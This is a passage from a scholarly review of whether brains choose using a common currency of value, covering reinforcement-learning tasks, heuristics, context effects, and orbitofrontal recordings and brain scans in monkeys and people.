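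In the redesigned task, each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second, and an alien on each planet gives a reward that drifts slowly over time. Suppose someone takes a ship from the first pair to the first planet and gets a large reward, and the next trial starts with the second pair. A planner knows which of the new ships flies to the same planet and takes it. Model-free learning raises the value only of the ship that made the trip, so it leaves the values of the new pair unchanged. The more a reward earned with one pair affects the next choice from the other pair, the more the person is planning.

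Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, ran two experiments with tasks of this kind. People planned more when planning was more accurate. Raising the reward for accurate choices made them plan even more, but not in a task where planning did not improve accuracy.

A hypothetical example illustrates why the second result matters. Suppose planning earns 6 points a trial, habit earns 5, and the effort of planning is as bad as losing 2 points. Habit is then better, because planning is worth only 4 points after subtracting the effort. If all rewards are five times as large and the effort is unchanged, planning is better, by 28 points to 25. But if both methods earn 5 points, planning is never worth the effort, however high the stakes. If participants had simply thought harder whenever more was at stake, they would have planned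 more in both tasks, and they didn't.

Through experience, people can also learn when planning is worthwhile. In *When models matter* (2026), Held and colleagues varied how often the pair of spaceships changed between trials. When the pair changes often, a planner has more chances to use what it learned from the other pair. Participants who had seen more frequent changes planned more in a later test.

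Choices that look model-free in the two-step task aren't necessarily habits in the sense of the devaluation test, so these experiments provide less evidence about rats pressing levers than they might seem to. Some researchers have doubted that the standard version of the task reveals a model-free system at all, though Ding found evidence of both model-free and model-based learning in a Caltech thesis with a large brain-imaging sample.

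Reflexes seem less open to this kind of calculation. Researchers measure them in people with tasks that separate the required action from the outcome at stake. *Pavlovian impatience* describes four types of trial, in which people must either act or hold still to win a reward or avoid a punishment. People tend to act when a cue promises a reward, even if they must hold still to earn it. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, Algermissen and den Ouden raised the stakes in such a task for 55 participants, who responded more slowly but were no better at overcoming the bias. If their brains had been weighing the effort of suppressing the reflex against the benefit, higher stakes should have helped.

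### Many values and no single function

Soltani and Koechlin (2021), in *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, argue that the brain holds many kinds of value at once and does not merge them into one utility function. Some values belong to cues, some belong to actions, and others come from imagining an outcome and responding to it as if it were present. They compete to control behaviour, with weights that change as conditions change. An animal may sometimes behave as if it maximised a single utility function, but that function would be an observer's description of its behaviour.

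Their evidence includes the finding that, in uncertain conditions, people and monkeys seem to add the probability of a reward to its size, whereas expected value multiplies the two. Both species seem to give probability less weight when the environment is changing quickly. Suppose option X pays 2 points with probability 0.8, and option Y pays 8 points with probability 0.2. Multiplying makes both worth 1.6. Adding requires first converting each number to a share of the total, so X has 0.8 of the probability and 0.2 of the points, and Y has the reverse.

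| Weight on probability | Score for X | Score for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, in a stable environment | 0.56 | 0.44 | X |
| 0.4, in a changing environment | 0.44 | 0.56 | Y |

The choice reverses although neither option has changed. This is good evidence against a fixed utility function over gambles, but weaker evidence against a single value at the moment of choice, because adding the two parts still gives each option one total. The additive model that Soltani and Koechlin favour even rescales the parts first to make them comparable.

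They also claim that no higher-level controller assigns weights to the systems. A system's influence depends on how reliably it has been predicting events, and they suggest that this reliability directly sets the strength of its neural signals. If so, the brain would not need to calculate which system is best.

### Scoring systems instead of options

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, accepts that systems can produce outputs that can't be compared directly. In his example, a planner values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a system trained by policy gradient recommends B. The recommendation has no magnitude, so it can't be compared with the 12.

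Sripada's solution is that the brain values each system by estimating how good it is to follow, given its past accuracy, its speed and the effort it takes. The brain then carries out the recommendation of the system with the higher score. He calls this meta-level valuation, as opposed to the options-level valuation of A and B, and cites the spaceship experiments in support.

Suppose that following the planner has brought an average of 9 units of reward per choice, minus 3 for time and effort, while following the policy learner has brought 7 with almost no time or effort. The scores are 6 and about 7, so the agent follows the policy learner and chooses B. If the planner is right this time, the agent gets 4 units instead of 12.

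Suppose A improves, and the planner's estimate rises from 12 to 20. The scores needn't change, because they summarise how well each system has done in the past, so the agent still chooses B. Some cue might raise the planner's score, as the announcement of higher rewards apparently did for people choosing spaceships. Without such a cue, the agent's choice doesn't respond to the value of A. If the agent's behaviour were organised to increase the value of the option it gets, a large enough improvement in A should change its choice.

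Scoring the systems therefore gives the arbitration between them a single target, but not necessarily the agent's behaviour as a whole. An investor who picks fund managers by past returns after fees is consistently after money, yet the portfolio may include shares that one manager bought out of sentiment. Behaviour as a whole would have the same target only if each system recommended actions that serve it and the scores covered every system that can move the body. The pigeons and chicks are a problem for the second condition, because a brain that scored "approach the food" by its results should soon have stopped following it. Dayan and colleagues allow that experience may adjust the weight of the reflex, but think evolution may have largely fixed it.

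Scoring also depends on an existing measure of reward. To know that following the planner brought 9 units, the brain must already have put meals, drinks and escapes from danger on one scale, at least when it learns from them. Effort has to go on that scale too. Meta-level valuation therefore can't explain how different goods become comparable, though it could explain how an agent copes when its systems' outputs aren't comparable.

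The spaceship results favour Sripada's account over Soltani and Koechlin's. Higher stakes don't make either system's predictions more reliable, so weights based on reliability alone can't explain why people planned more when the stakes went up, but only when planning was more accurate. Sripada also cites experiments on how people choose between rules of thumb, in which a model that learned the value of each rule did better than simpler alternatives, but he says that the evidence overall is "certainly not decisive". High stakes didn't help people overcome Pavlovian biases, which suggests that the scoring may not extend to reflexes, even if he is right about planning and habit.

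The timing of the scoring also matters, and Sripada leaves it open. Both systems might work out their answers before the brain settles which to follow, or both might start and the faster one control behaviour unless something overrides it. Or the brain might pick a system first and run only that one. This would save the most effort, because the planner would run only when chosen. But if the brain picked the policy learner, it would never calculate the 12 and the 4, and the agent would choose B without having compared it with A.

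## Whether choosing between unlike options requires a common currency

Many researchers believe that choosing between things as different as food and safety usually requires a common currency, a single scale on which the agent values both, though an agent acting from habit can choose without comparing its options. Others think that brains mostly choose without a common currency. The two sides disagree partly because researchers use the term for several different claims.

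### Patterns and processes

*Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014) distinguishes an ultimate currency, which is a pattern in an agent's choices, from a proximal currency, which is a quantity in the process that produces them. If all of a rat's choices fit one ranking of water, seeds and an empty corner, it has an ultimate currency, whatever happens in its brain. It has a proximal currency only if its brain represents the value of each option and uses those values to choose.

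In 1986 the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed fitness as an ultimate currency. They argued that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage needs one measure for the benefits and drawbacks of everything an animal could do. In practice, biologists have had most success with narrower measures, such as the rate at which a foraging animal gains energy. Economists' utility is also an ultimate currency, but it requires only that choices be consistent, not that they help the animal reproduce.

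The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed pleasure as a proximal currency. On this view, someone deciding whether to walk through the cold to a good restaurant weighs the pleasure of the meal against the discomfort of the walk. Neuroeconomists, who combine economics with brain research, look for utility itself in the brain.

Fitness, pleasure and utility can differ. People choose to have sex using contraception, which doesn't increase their fitness, and mountaineers choose very painful expeditions. Spurrett concludes that at most one of the current proposals for a proximal currency can be correct, because if several were, each choice would have more causes than it needs. That doesn't seem to follow if the brain has several control systems, each of which could use a different quantity, although none of those quantities would then be common to all choices.

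A pattern in behaviour doesn't prove that the brain contains a matching quantity. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they meet, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them. They release a hormone during laying that stops their mouths from moving, so they behave as if they valued their offspring more than a meal.

### Two definitions

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that brains don't use a common currency by default. They define value as a single cardinal number for the worth of a particular item or outcome, in units that apply to every kind of good. This number must not depend on what else is on offer.

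Sripada, who defends the common currency, defines it as a single continuous dimension that represents how good or bad the options are expected to be overall. The dimension must represent magnitudes, but these can be either the values of the options or just the differences between them.

Suppose a rat's brain represents water as better than seeds by 2, but never represents seeds as worth 4 or water as worth 6. This could be a common currency by Sripada's definition, but it is only a preference by Hayden and Niv's. Hayden and Niv's definition is also narrower because it covers only the worth of a single reward, the $r$ in the temporal-difference error, and excludes the expected sum of future rewards, $V$. Sripada's covers the expected value of an option, or of a control system when the brain scores systems instead of options.

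### The number of trade-offs

One old argument for a common currency, which Sripada calls the "How else?" argument, is that nothing else could make trade-offs among many goods manageable. Suppose an animal deals with 100 kinds of goods. With a common currency, it can store one value for each and work out every exchange rate from those 100 numbers. Without one, it would need a separate exchange rate for each of the 4,950 pairs. If a certain food stopped being nourishing, an animal with a common currency would change one number, while an animal without one would change 99. Separate exchange rates could also contradict one another. In reality, the animal would need even more than 4,950 of them, because the tenth seed is usually worth less than the first.

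Some behaviour suggests that animals add up unlike rewards. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain, and found that the rats valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of its parts. They concluded that orderly choice is possible only if the brain represents all the competing rewards on one dimension. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher accept this argument in their 2012 review, *The root of all value*, but treat it mainly as a reason to look for evidence. *The root of all value* (2014), a commentary on the review with the same title, points out that a different mechanism might also produce orderly choices.

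The argument shows that brains are unlikely to store a complete table of exchange rates. It is less effective against less demanding alternatives, such as rules of thumb and learned policies. Many choices also don't require a precise exchange rate. In Hayden and Niv's example, a very thirsty person choosing between an orange and a car takes the orange, while someone who has to travel takes the car. When options are close, people can be strangely bad at trading one good for another. Some spend so long choosing a brand of tuna that the time is worth far more than the money they save, which is surprising if their brains routinely value time and money in the same units.

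### Rules of thumb

Psychologists have found many heuristics, or decision shortcuts, that choose an option without calculating its total value. One is the priority heuristic, proposed in 2006 for choices between gambles. When no losses are possible, it works like this:

1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the better smallest gain.
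2. Otherwise, compare the chances of ending up with the smallest gain. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

In the first of Allais's choices, the smallest gains are 2,400 dollars and nothing. They differ by much more than a tenth of 2,500 dollars, so the heuristic selects the certain 2,400. In the second choice, the smallest gain is nothing for both options, and the chances of getting nothing are 66% and 67%. These chances are too close to decide the choice, so the heuristic selects the gamble with the top prize of 2,500. Many people make this pair of choices, which no utility function fits.

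The heuristic can also produce cycles. Take a 50% chance of 10 dollars, a 44% chance of 11 and a 38% chance of 12. The chance of getting nothing differs by only 6 points between the first and second gambles, and between the second and third, so someone using the heuristic chooses the second over the first and the third over the second. But the first and third differ by 12 points, so the same person chooses the first over the third.

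The priority heuristic's match with people's choices doesn't prove that they use it. Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, varied the three considerations independently and found no support for the heuristic. That counts against this heuristic, but people may use others. When participants in experiments can choose which information to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, instead of finishing one option at a time.

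A process that never calculates an option's total value can still contain something that correlates with it. Hayden and Niv give the example of a swarm of bees looking for a new home. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways, but each scout checks only three or four of these differences, poorly, and then advertises the site to the other bees. Sites that attract supporters attract still more. A researcher who measured the advertising would find that it correlated with each site's overall value, though no bee had calculated that value.

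Sripada concedes that someone using a heuristic doesn't choose directly between the options by their value. But he argues that people choose the heuristic itself by meta-level valuation, as the brain may choose between control systems, so value still affects the decision. This may explain why heuristics often work well, but it doesn't show that people compare the options themselves in a common currency. He also notes that the priority heuristic needs magnitudes within each attribute, but comparing dollars with dollars doesn't require an exchange rate between dollars and anything else.

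### Policies without option values

An agent can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Sripada illustrates Hayden and Niv's argument with rock, paper, scissors, where the best policy is to play each move a third of the time. Those probabilities would be the same for a prize of one dollar or a thousand, so what a win is worth can't be worked out from them.

Hayden and Niv think that brains may often learn policies directly, perhaps by a method called actor-critic learning. One part, the critic, estimates the value of the whole situation. The other, the actor, stores a tendency to take each action. In one of their examples, four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If an animal starts by choosing at random, the critic's estimate will approach the average, 2.25 drops. The prediction errors for the four actions are then −1.25, −0.25, +0.75 and +0.75, so the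 animal becomes more likely to take the last two. As it does, the critic's estimate rises towards 3, and chance determines which of the two best actions becomes more likely.

The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The critic stores the value of the situation and the actor stores which action to take, but neither stores the value of each action. If the third action became impossible, the remaining weights would all be 0, so the animal would have no basis for preferring 3 drops to 1. An animal that had learned the action values would immediately take the fourth action.

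In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, which they hadn't learned about together, they tended to choose the punishing one. If the rewarding options were worth 0.75 and 0.25 on average, and the punishing options −0.25 and −0.75, that would mean choosing −0.25 over 0.25.

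Hayden and Niv argue that value learning can't explain why people preferred the better punishing option to the worse rewarding one, whereas policy learning can, because the punishing option had been the better choice in its pair. But people might instead have learned how much each option was worth relative to the average of its pair. The worse rewarding option would then be worth 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the better punishing one −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25. The result is good evidence against values that don't depend on the alternatives, but it doesn't show that people learned no values.

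Some evidence for policy learning also comes from mice. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward that followed a cue after a delay. A REINFORCE model, which adjusts the policy directly, fitted their behaviour better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters. But the mice weren't choosing between different kinds of reward, so the experiment doesn't show how animals make trade-offs.

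Sripada replies that policy-learning methods also depend on a common currency, though only during learning. If one action brings food and another brings safety, the learning rule needs comparable numbers for the two outcomes to adjust the policy correctly. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) similarly argues that policy-gradient methods need value for learning but not for acting. It traces this need to the standard framework's assumption that the goal is to maximise reward, so changing the algorithm doesn't remove the need.

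Hayden and Niv acknowledge that reinforcement learning presupposes a common-currency reward, and deny only that this reward must have the consistency that economists require. They define value as the worth of a single reward, so their alternative seems to need value in that sense while the agent is learning. Their case is therefore mainly about how the brain chooses. But brains may also have learning methods that don't maximise reward. For example, a habit that grows stronger through repetition alone needs no common currency for learning or for choice.

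### Preferences constructed when someone asks

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed that people construct a preference when they choose, rather than looking up a stored value. Part of the evidence is that people value the same item differently depending on how they are asked. Experimenters can also make people like an item more by drawing their attention to it or getting them to choose it, although neither should change what it is worth.

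Hayden and Niv make a similar point with an old gambling problem. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 1 dollar if the first toss is heads, and it doubles with each further toss. The expected prize is infinite, because each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to it, but people won't pay even 10 dollars to play.

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by supposing that the utility of money grows logarithmically. In a simple version, where utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth 2 dollars. But the same function makes an even chance of 1 dollar or 10,000 dollars worth only 100 dollars, which seems far too little. Hayden and Niv conclude that a utility curve steep enough to explain the coin game doesn't generalise to other choices.

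These findings count against a fixed store of values, but the brain could still use a common currency by constructing values when it needs them. A shopper who assigns a number to each of two coats and buys the one with the higher number has used a common currency, even if she would have assigned different numbers in another shop. Hayden and Niv warn that this defence can become as trivial as a reward function fitted to every choice, if the value of an apple can depend on whether someone has just eaten, chosen or seen an orange. The defence therefore needs a testable account of how the brain constructs values.

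### A near-copy of one option

Sripada finds such an account in models of context effects, in which an extra option changes how people choose between the others. In his example of the similarity effect, people choose between two job candidates. A has a good personality but a weak work ethic, and B is the reverse. Half the people choose each. When a third candidate, S, joins them, with a slightly better personality and a slightly weaker work ethic than A, the shares become roughly 25% for A, 25% for S and 50% for B.

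If all three candidates had equal fixed values and people made random, unrelated mistakes, as in the noisily rational model, each candidate would get a third of the choices. But the observed shares alone don't prove that anyone is inconsistent, because they would be about the same if half the people always put personality first and the other half always put work ethic first. The attraction effect is stronger evidence of inconsistency. Adding a candidate who is slightly worse than A in every way can make people choose A more often, which no group with fixed rankings would do.

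Multi-attribute decision field theory explains the similarity effect through shifts in attention during a decision. At each moment a person attends to one attribute and updates a running total for each option, adding the option's score on that attribute minus the average score of the others. Suppose option A scores 8 for personality and 2 for work ethic, B scores 2 and 8, and S is so close to A that we can give it the same scores. When the person attends to personality, A gets 8 − (2 + 8)/2 = 3, S also gets 3, and B gets 2 − 8 = −6.

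| Where attention goes | A | S | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moment on personality | +3 | +3 | −6 |
| One moment on work ethic | −3 | −3 | +6 |
| Six moments on personality, three on work ethic | +9 | +9 | −18 |
| Three moments on personality, six on work ethic | −9 | −9 | +18 |

If attention is equally likely to favour either attribute, B wins half the time. A and S have the highest totals the other half of the time, and random noise decides between them, so each wins about a quarter. (In the full model, the person stops when one total reaches a threshold, not after a set number of moments.)

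The running totals are a common currency in Sripada's sense, because they combine advantages in personality and work ethic. They don't meet Hayden and Niv's definition, because they depend on the other options. For each moment spent on personality, A gains 6 (8 − 2) when B is the only rival, but only 3 when S is added. The model adds up advantages even though it compares options one attribute at a time, so people who tend to look up information in that order may still add it up.

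### Covering values

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject a universal currency. They argue that people can compare options only with respect to a covering value, which depends on their current goal or state. Suppose a university is choosing between two lecturers using their teaching scores out of 10 and their h-indexes, which are based on how often other researchers cite their work. The first has an h-index of 62 and a teaching score of 4, and the second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The university should choose the first if it wants research and the second if it wants teaching. Walasek and Brown argue that no further quantity, such as "academic quality", could determine whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

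Trade-offs are still possible within one covering value. If being outgoing and being conscientious both improve teaching, a lecturer with a lot of one trait may need less of the other. The two traits could have quite different weights for research.

On this account, many preference reversals aren't mistakes. Someone may choose a sorbet when thirsty and a bag of chips when hungry because a different covering value applies. Walasek and Brown think context effects may arise in a similar way, because experimenters rarely tell participants which covering value to use. They predict that these effects would disappear if, for example, people choosing a phone knew they should care most about its battery. But decision field theory would predict much the same if attention stayed on the battery, so this experiment couldn't easily distinguish the two accounts.

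Choices are harder when two covering values matter at once. The person can then use only one of them, or count how many favour each option. Since differences on one covering value can't compensate for differences on another, only the order of the options on each is useful. Arrow's theorem then implies that some inconsistency is possible. Walasek and Brown give the example of three apartments ranked on seven attributes, where a lower total is better:

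| Attributes | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, facilities, lighting | 1st on each | 2nd on each | 3rd on each |
| Rent, parking | 3rd on each | 1st on each | 2nd on each |
| Size, decoration | 2nd on each | 3rd on each | 1st on each |
| Total of the seven ranks | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Total if apartment 2 is no longer available | 11 | – | 10 |

Apartment 1 is the best of the three, but if someone else rents apartment 2, apartment 3 becomes better than apartment 1, even though neither has changed.

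Experiments by Deparis and colleagues provide some direct evidence that people find options incomparable. People chose between two apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. When they could also answer that they were unable to compare the two, they did so almost 20% of the time, often where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. This shows that people distinguish being unable to compare options from being indifferent between them, but they may also say they can't compare options when they are just very uncertain about their value.

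The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that some easy choices show that people can trade off very different goods. In his example, a pregnant woman has a dangerous brain infection, and the treatment raises her chance of a miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept the treatment without hesitation. Walasek and Brown reply that she could do so without a common currency, for instance by following a rule that ignores tiny risks. An experimenter could test this by describing infections of different severity and finding the highest risk of miscarriage that people would accept to treat each one. That risk would rise with the severity of the infection if people were making trade-offs, but not if they were applying a fixed cut-off.

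The account also doesn't explain how a person decides which covering value to use first. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that if no higher value ranks the covering values, something else must set their order. Hunger or the wording of a question could do so. But if the brain chose between goals by estimating how much each was worth, it would still be using a common currency, only to compare goals rather than options.

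### Whether the defence changes the claim

Sripada distinguishes the mechanistic common currency of neuroscience from the axiomatic one of economics. The axiomatic kind is a utility function, which cannot exist if preferences are inconsistent. The mechanistic kind is a quantity in the brain that causes choices, and it can exist even if those choices are inconsistent, as in decision field theory. This distinction is a fair defence of the original thesis, because neuroeconomists were already making a claim about the brain. But it means that whether choices are consistent is, on its own, weak evidence about whether a common currency exists. The mechanistic kind also allows an option's value to depend on the other options available, which Hayden and Niv's definition excludes.

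The distinction between the decision phase and the learning phase changes the thesis much more. Sripada first describes the common-currency view as the claim that people choose the option with the highest expected value. An agent with a common currency only in the learning phase doesn't do this. The simple policy-gradient agent that chose between A and B received a single number as its reward, so by Sripada's standard it relied on a common currency. Yet once trained, it chose A without representing what A was worth. If a common currency in the learning phase is enough, every agent trained by reinforcement learning supports the thesis, including those that never compare their options. Hayden and Niv largely accept this weaker thesis.

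Sripada answers the charge that his view is unfalsifiable by tying it to specific mechanisms for learning, comparing options and arbitrating between systems, any of which could turn out to be wrong. He also expects the common currency to apply in only some areas of psychology. But evidence for a common currency in learning isn't evidence for one at the moment of choice. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour when an animal first has to choose between rewards it has learned about separately. Values on one scale would let it compare the rewards at once, whereas a learned policy would only specify what to do in each of the original situations.

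## Brain recordings, scans and interventions on option value

Choices alone can't show whether a brain uses a common currency, so neuroscientists have looked for one directly. They have mostly studied the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eyes, and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). Activity in both regions changes with the value of options, but it could do so for other reasons, for instance because valuable things attract attention. A signal that worked as a common currency for choice would pass four tests:

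- Unlike goods: it tracks value across goods that have little in common, such as food and money, and not only across two drinks.
- Exchange rate: if an animal finds one drop of juice as good as four drops of water, both produce the same signal.
- Identity: the signal reveals how much an option is worth but not what the option is.
- Intervention: changing the signal changes the animal's choices.

A brain region can pass the exchange-rate test and still fail the identity test. For example, its total activity might match the animal's preferences even though it has one set of neurons for juice and another for water.

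### Monkeys choosing between juices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from 931 orbitofrontal neurons while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Coloured squares on a screen showed each offer, with the colour indicating the juice and the number of squares the amount. The monkeys preferred juice A when the amounts were equal, but switched to juice B when offered enough of it. The ratio of amounts at which they chose each juice equally often gives the exchange rate. In one session, a drop of A was worth 4.1 drops of B.

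To find this point, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the choices. A common version is

$$P(\text{choose B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,[\ln(q_B/q_A)\, -\, \ln\rho]}}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the amounts on offer, $\rho$ is the exchange rate, and $\eta$ is the steepness of the curve. In a later experiment with mice, one animal had an exchange rate of 2.2 and a steepness of 2.1. The formula then gives a 16% chance of choosing B when the amounts are equal, 45% when there is twice as much B, and 78% when there is four times as much. A lower steepness means noisier choices.

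The neurons that responded to the task fell into three classes:

| Class | What its firing follows |
|---|---|
| Offer value | The value of one particular juice on offer, whichever juice the monkey takes |
| Chosen value | The value of the juice the monkey takes, whichever juice it is |
| Chosen juice | Which juice the monkey takes, whatever the amount |

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, report that these three variables explained the neurons' activity better than many alternatives, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between their values. According to *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, 20 artificial networks trained to make such choices all developed the same classes. The classes may therefore be a natural solution to this kind of task, but this doesn't establish what each one does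 in a monkey.

Exchange rates can be used to test whether the chosen-value cells track value or volume. Suppose a cell adds 2 spikes a second for each drop of B that the monkey chooses. If a drop of A is worth 4.1 drops of B, the cell should add 8.2 spikes a second for each drop of A, whereas a cell that tracked volume would add 2. Dividing the increase per drop of A by the increase per drop of B gives an exchange rate from the neurons alone. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes this calculation, and the result was indistinguishable from the exchange rate in the monkeys' choices.

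Chosen-value cells also pass the identity test, at least for juices, but they may reflect the result of a comparison instead of contributing to it, since no option is chosen until the comparison is made. Offer-value cells could supply the values that the brain compares, but each responds to only one juice, so they fail the identity test. In the original experiment, it was also hard to be sure that they tracked value at all, because only the amount of each juice varied. A cell that tracked the amount of apple juice would have looked the same as one that tracked its value.

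### More than one kind of value

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review later studies in which OFC neurons combined the amount of juice with its probability, its delay or the effort of getting it. In one study, neurons that responded one way to a larger reward responded the opposite way to a longer delay, as expected if both affect a single value. In another, Watson and Platt found that male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and that the activity of OFC neurons tracked the combined value of juice and picture. This comes closer to the unlike-goods test than any comparison of two juices.

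Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, offered monkeys bundles that combined two juices. An indifference curve joins all the bundles that an animal finds equally good. If a monkey is indifferent between a bundle with 4 drops of juice A and 1 of juice B and a bundle with 2 drops of A and 5 of B, a value signal should be the same for both. Some neurons responded equally to equally valued bundles, within the precision of the behavioural measurements, while others responded to the two juices separately.

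Researchers have also tested neurons against von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, by which some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, found such gambles for two monkeys and recorded from the amygdala, a region deep in the brain that is connected to the OFC. The neurons responded about equally to options that the monkey found equally good, even when it saw the cues without having a choice to make. The experiment tested trade-offs between the probability and size of a reward, but not between different kinds of good.

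Hayden and Niv's definition of value adds a stricter condition, that an option's value must not depend on the alternatives. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tested this in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007) by changing the alternative juice. A cell that tracked the value of apple juice typically responded the same way whether the alternative was, say, grape juice or water. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that this explains why animals rarely prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that fixed values rule out.

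But the neurons' firing does depend on the range of values the animal has recently encountered. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that an offer-value cell responds less steeply when the range is wider. Suppose a drop of A is worth 2, a drop of B is worth 1, and each cell can increase its firing by at most 20 spikes a second.

| | Largest offer | Largest value | Spikes for one drop |
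|---|---|---|---|
| Juice A, first session | 4 drops | 8 | 5 |
| Juice B, both sessions | 8 drops | 8 | 2.5 |
| Juice A, second session | 8 drops | 16 | 2.5 |

In the first session, a drop of A produces twice as many spikes as a drop of B, which matches the exchange rate. In the second, the two produce the same number. If the brain compared the spikes directly, the monkey would now treat a drop of A as worth only one drop of B. Real monkeys' preferences didn't shift when the range changed, so a later stage of the decision process must correct for the range before comparing the responses. The firing of these cells is therefore not itself a common currency, because the same number of spikes can represent different values.

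### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

In the juice experiments, one set of squares showed both the kind of juice and the amount. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) used a separate coloured bar for each attribute of each drink. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of receiving them, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

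For some colours a taller bar was better, and for others it was worse. The monkeys made more mistakes when the sweetness bars of the two drinks followed opposite rules, but not when the two bars of the same drink did. Opposite rules within a drink should have made its bars harder to combine, so the monkeys were apparently comparing sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, at least some of the time. Their eyes also moved more often between the two sweetness bars or the two probability bars than between the two bars of one drink.

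Perkins and Rich recorded from 322 OFC neurons. At any moment, about 10% responded to both the sweetness and the probability of the drink the monkey went on to choose, as would be expected of neurons that signal its overall value. Almost none responded to both attributes of the rejected drink. Between 20% and 30% responded to only one attribute.

Clear signs of a comparison appeared only when the researchers took the monkeys' gaze into account. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at a sweetness bar, neurons tended to fire more if that drink was sweeter and less if the other drink was sweeter. When the monkey looked at the other sweetness bar, the two drinks' effects on firing swapped. On average, the firing followed the attribute in view minus the matching attribute of the other drink.

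Decision field theory, which keeps a running total of such differences as attention shifts, works much like this. The monkeys' choices also fitted a weighted sum of sweetness and probability, so they traded one against the other. If the OFC mostly carries the differences, the running total could be kept elsewhere in the brain, and the monkeys would still have a common currency in Sripada's sense. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that the OFC first calculates each option's overall value and then compares the two.

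The two attributes in this experiment belonged to one drink, and showing them as separate bars may have encouraged the monkeys to compare them separately. A single cue for the whole offer leaves less opportunity for such comparisons. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, used single cues that appeared one after the other. When the second cue appeared, many OFC neurons responded to the difference in value between the two options. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 systematic review, lists whether choices always require an integrated value as an unresolved question.

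### Scans of people choosing between food, goods and money

Human experiments have compared unlike goods more extensively, usually with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. In 2009, Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people as they made choices about snacks, trinkets and money. Activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) varied with the value of all three.

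In 2011, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher tested whether the brain values food and money on a single scale. Their hungry and thirsty participants made risky choices for each. A region around the hypothalamus mainly tracked the value of food, and the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain, mainly tracked the value of money. The vmPFC and the striatum each had an area that tracked both, but only the vmPFC's activity significantly matched a single scale suitable for choosing between them.

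In 2013, Oscar Bartra and colleagues combined the results of 206 fMRI studies. Activity in the vmPFC and the lower part of the striatum rose with value, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome. This was true for money and for other rewards such as food. Other regions, including the anterior insula, responded to both very good and very bad outcomes. Those regions probably track how important or arousing something is, which is easy to confuse with value in an experiment that uses only rewards.

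The scans pass the unlike-goods test, but fMRI is poorly suited to the identity test. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. A voxel can respond to both snacks and trinkets because the same neurons respond to both or because it contains some neurons for each. Averaging across voxels creates the same problem, as in this invented case:

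| | Activity in voxel 1 | Activity in voxel 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack of low value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snack of high value | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Trinket of low value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trinket of high value | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A computer program trained to predict the value of snacks from these voxels would rely on voxel 1 and so fail with trinkets, even though the voxels' average activity rises equally for both and so looks like a common currency. If a program trained on one kind of good can predict the value of another, the pattern of activity doesn't depend on the kind of good.

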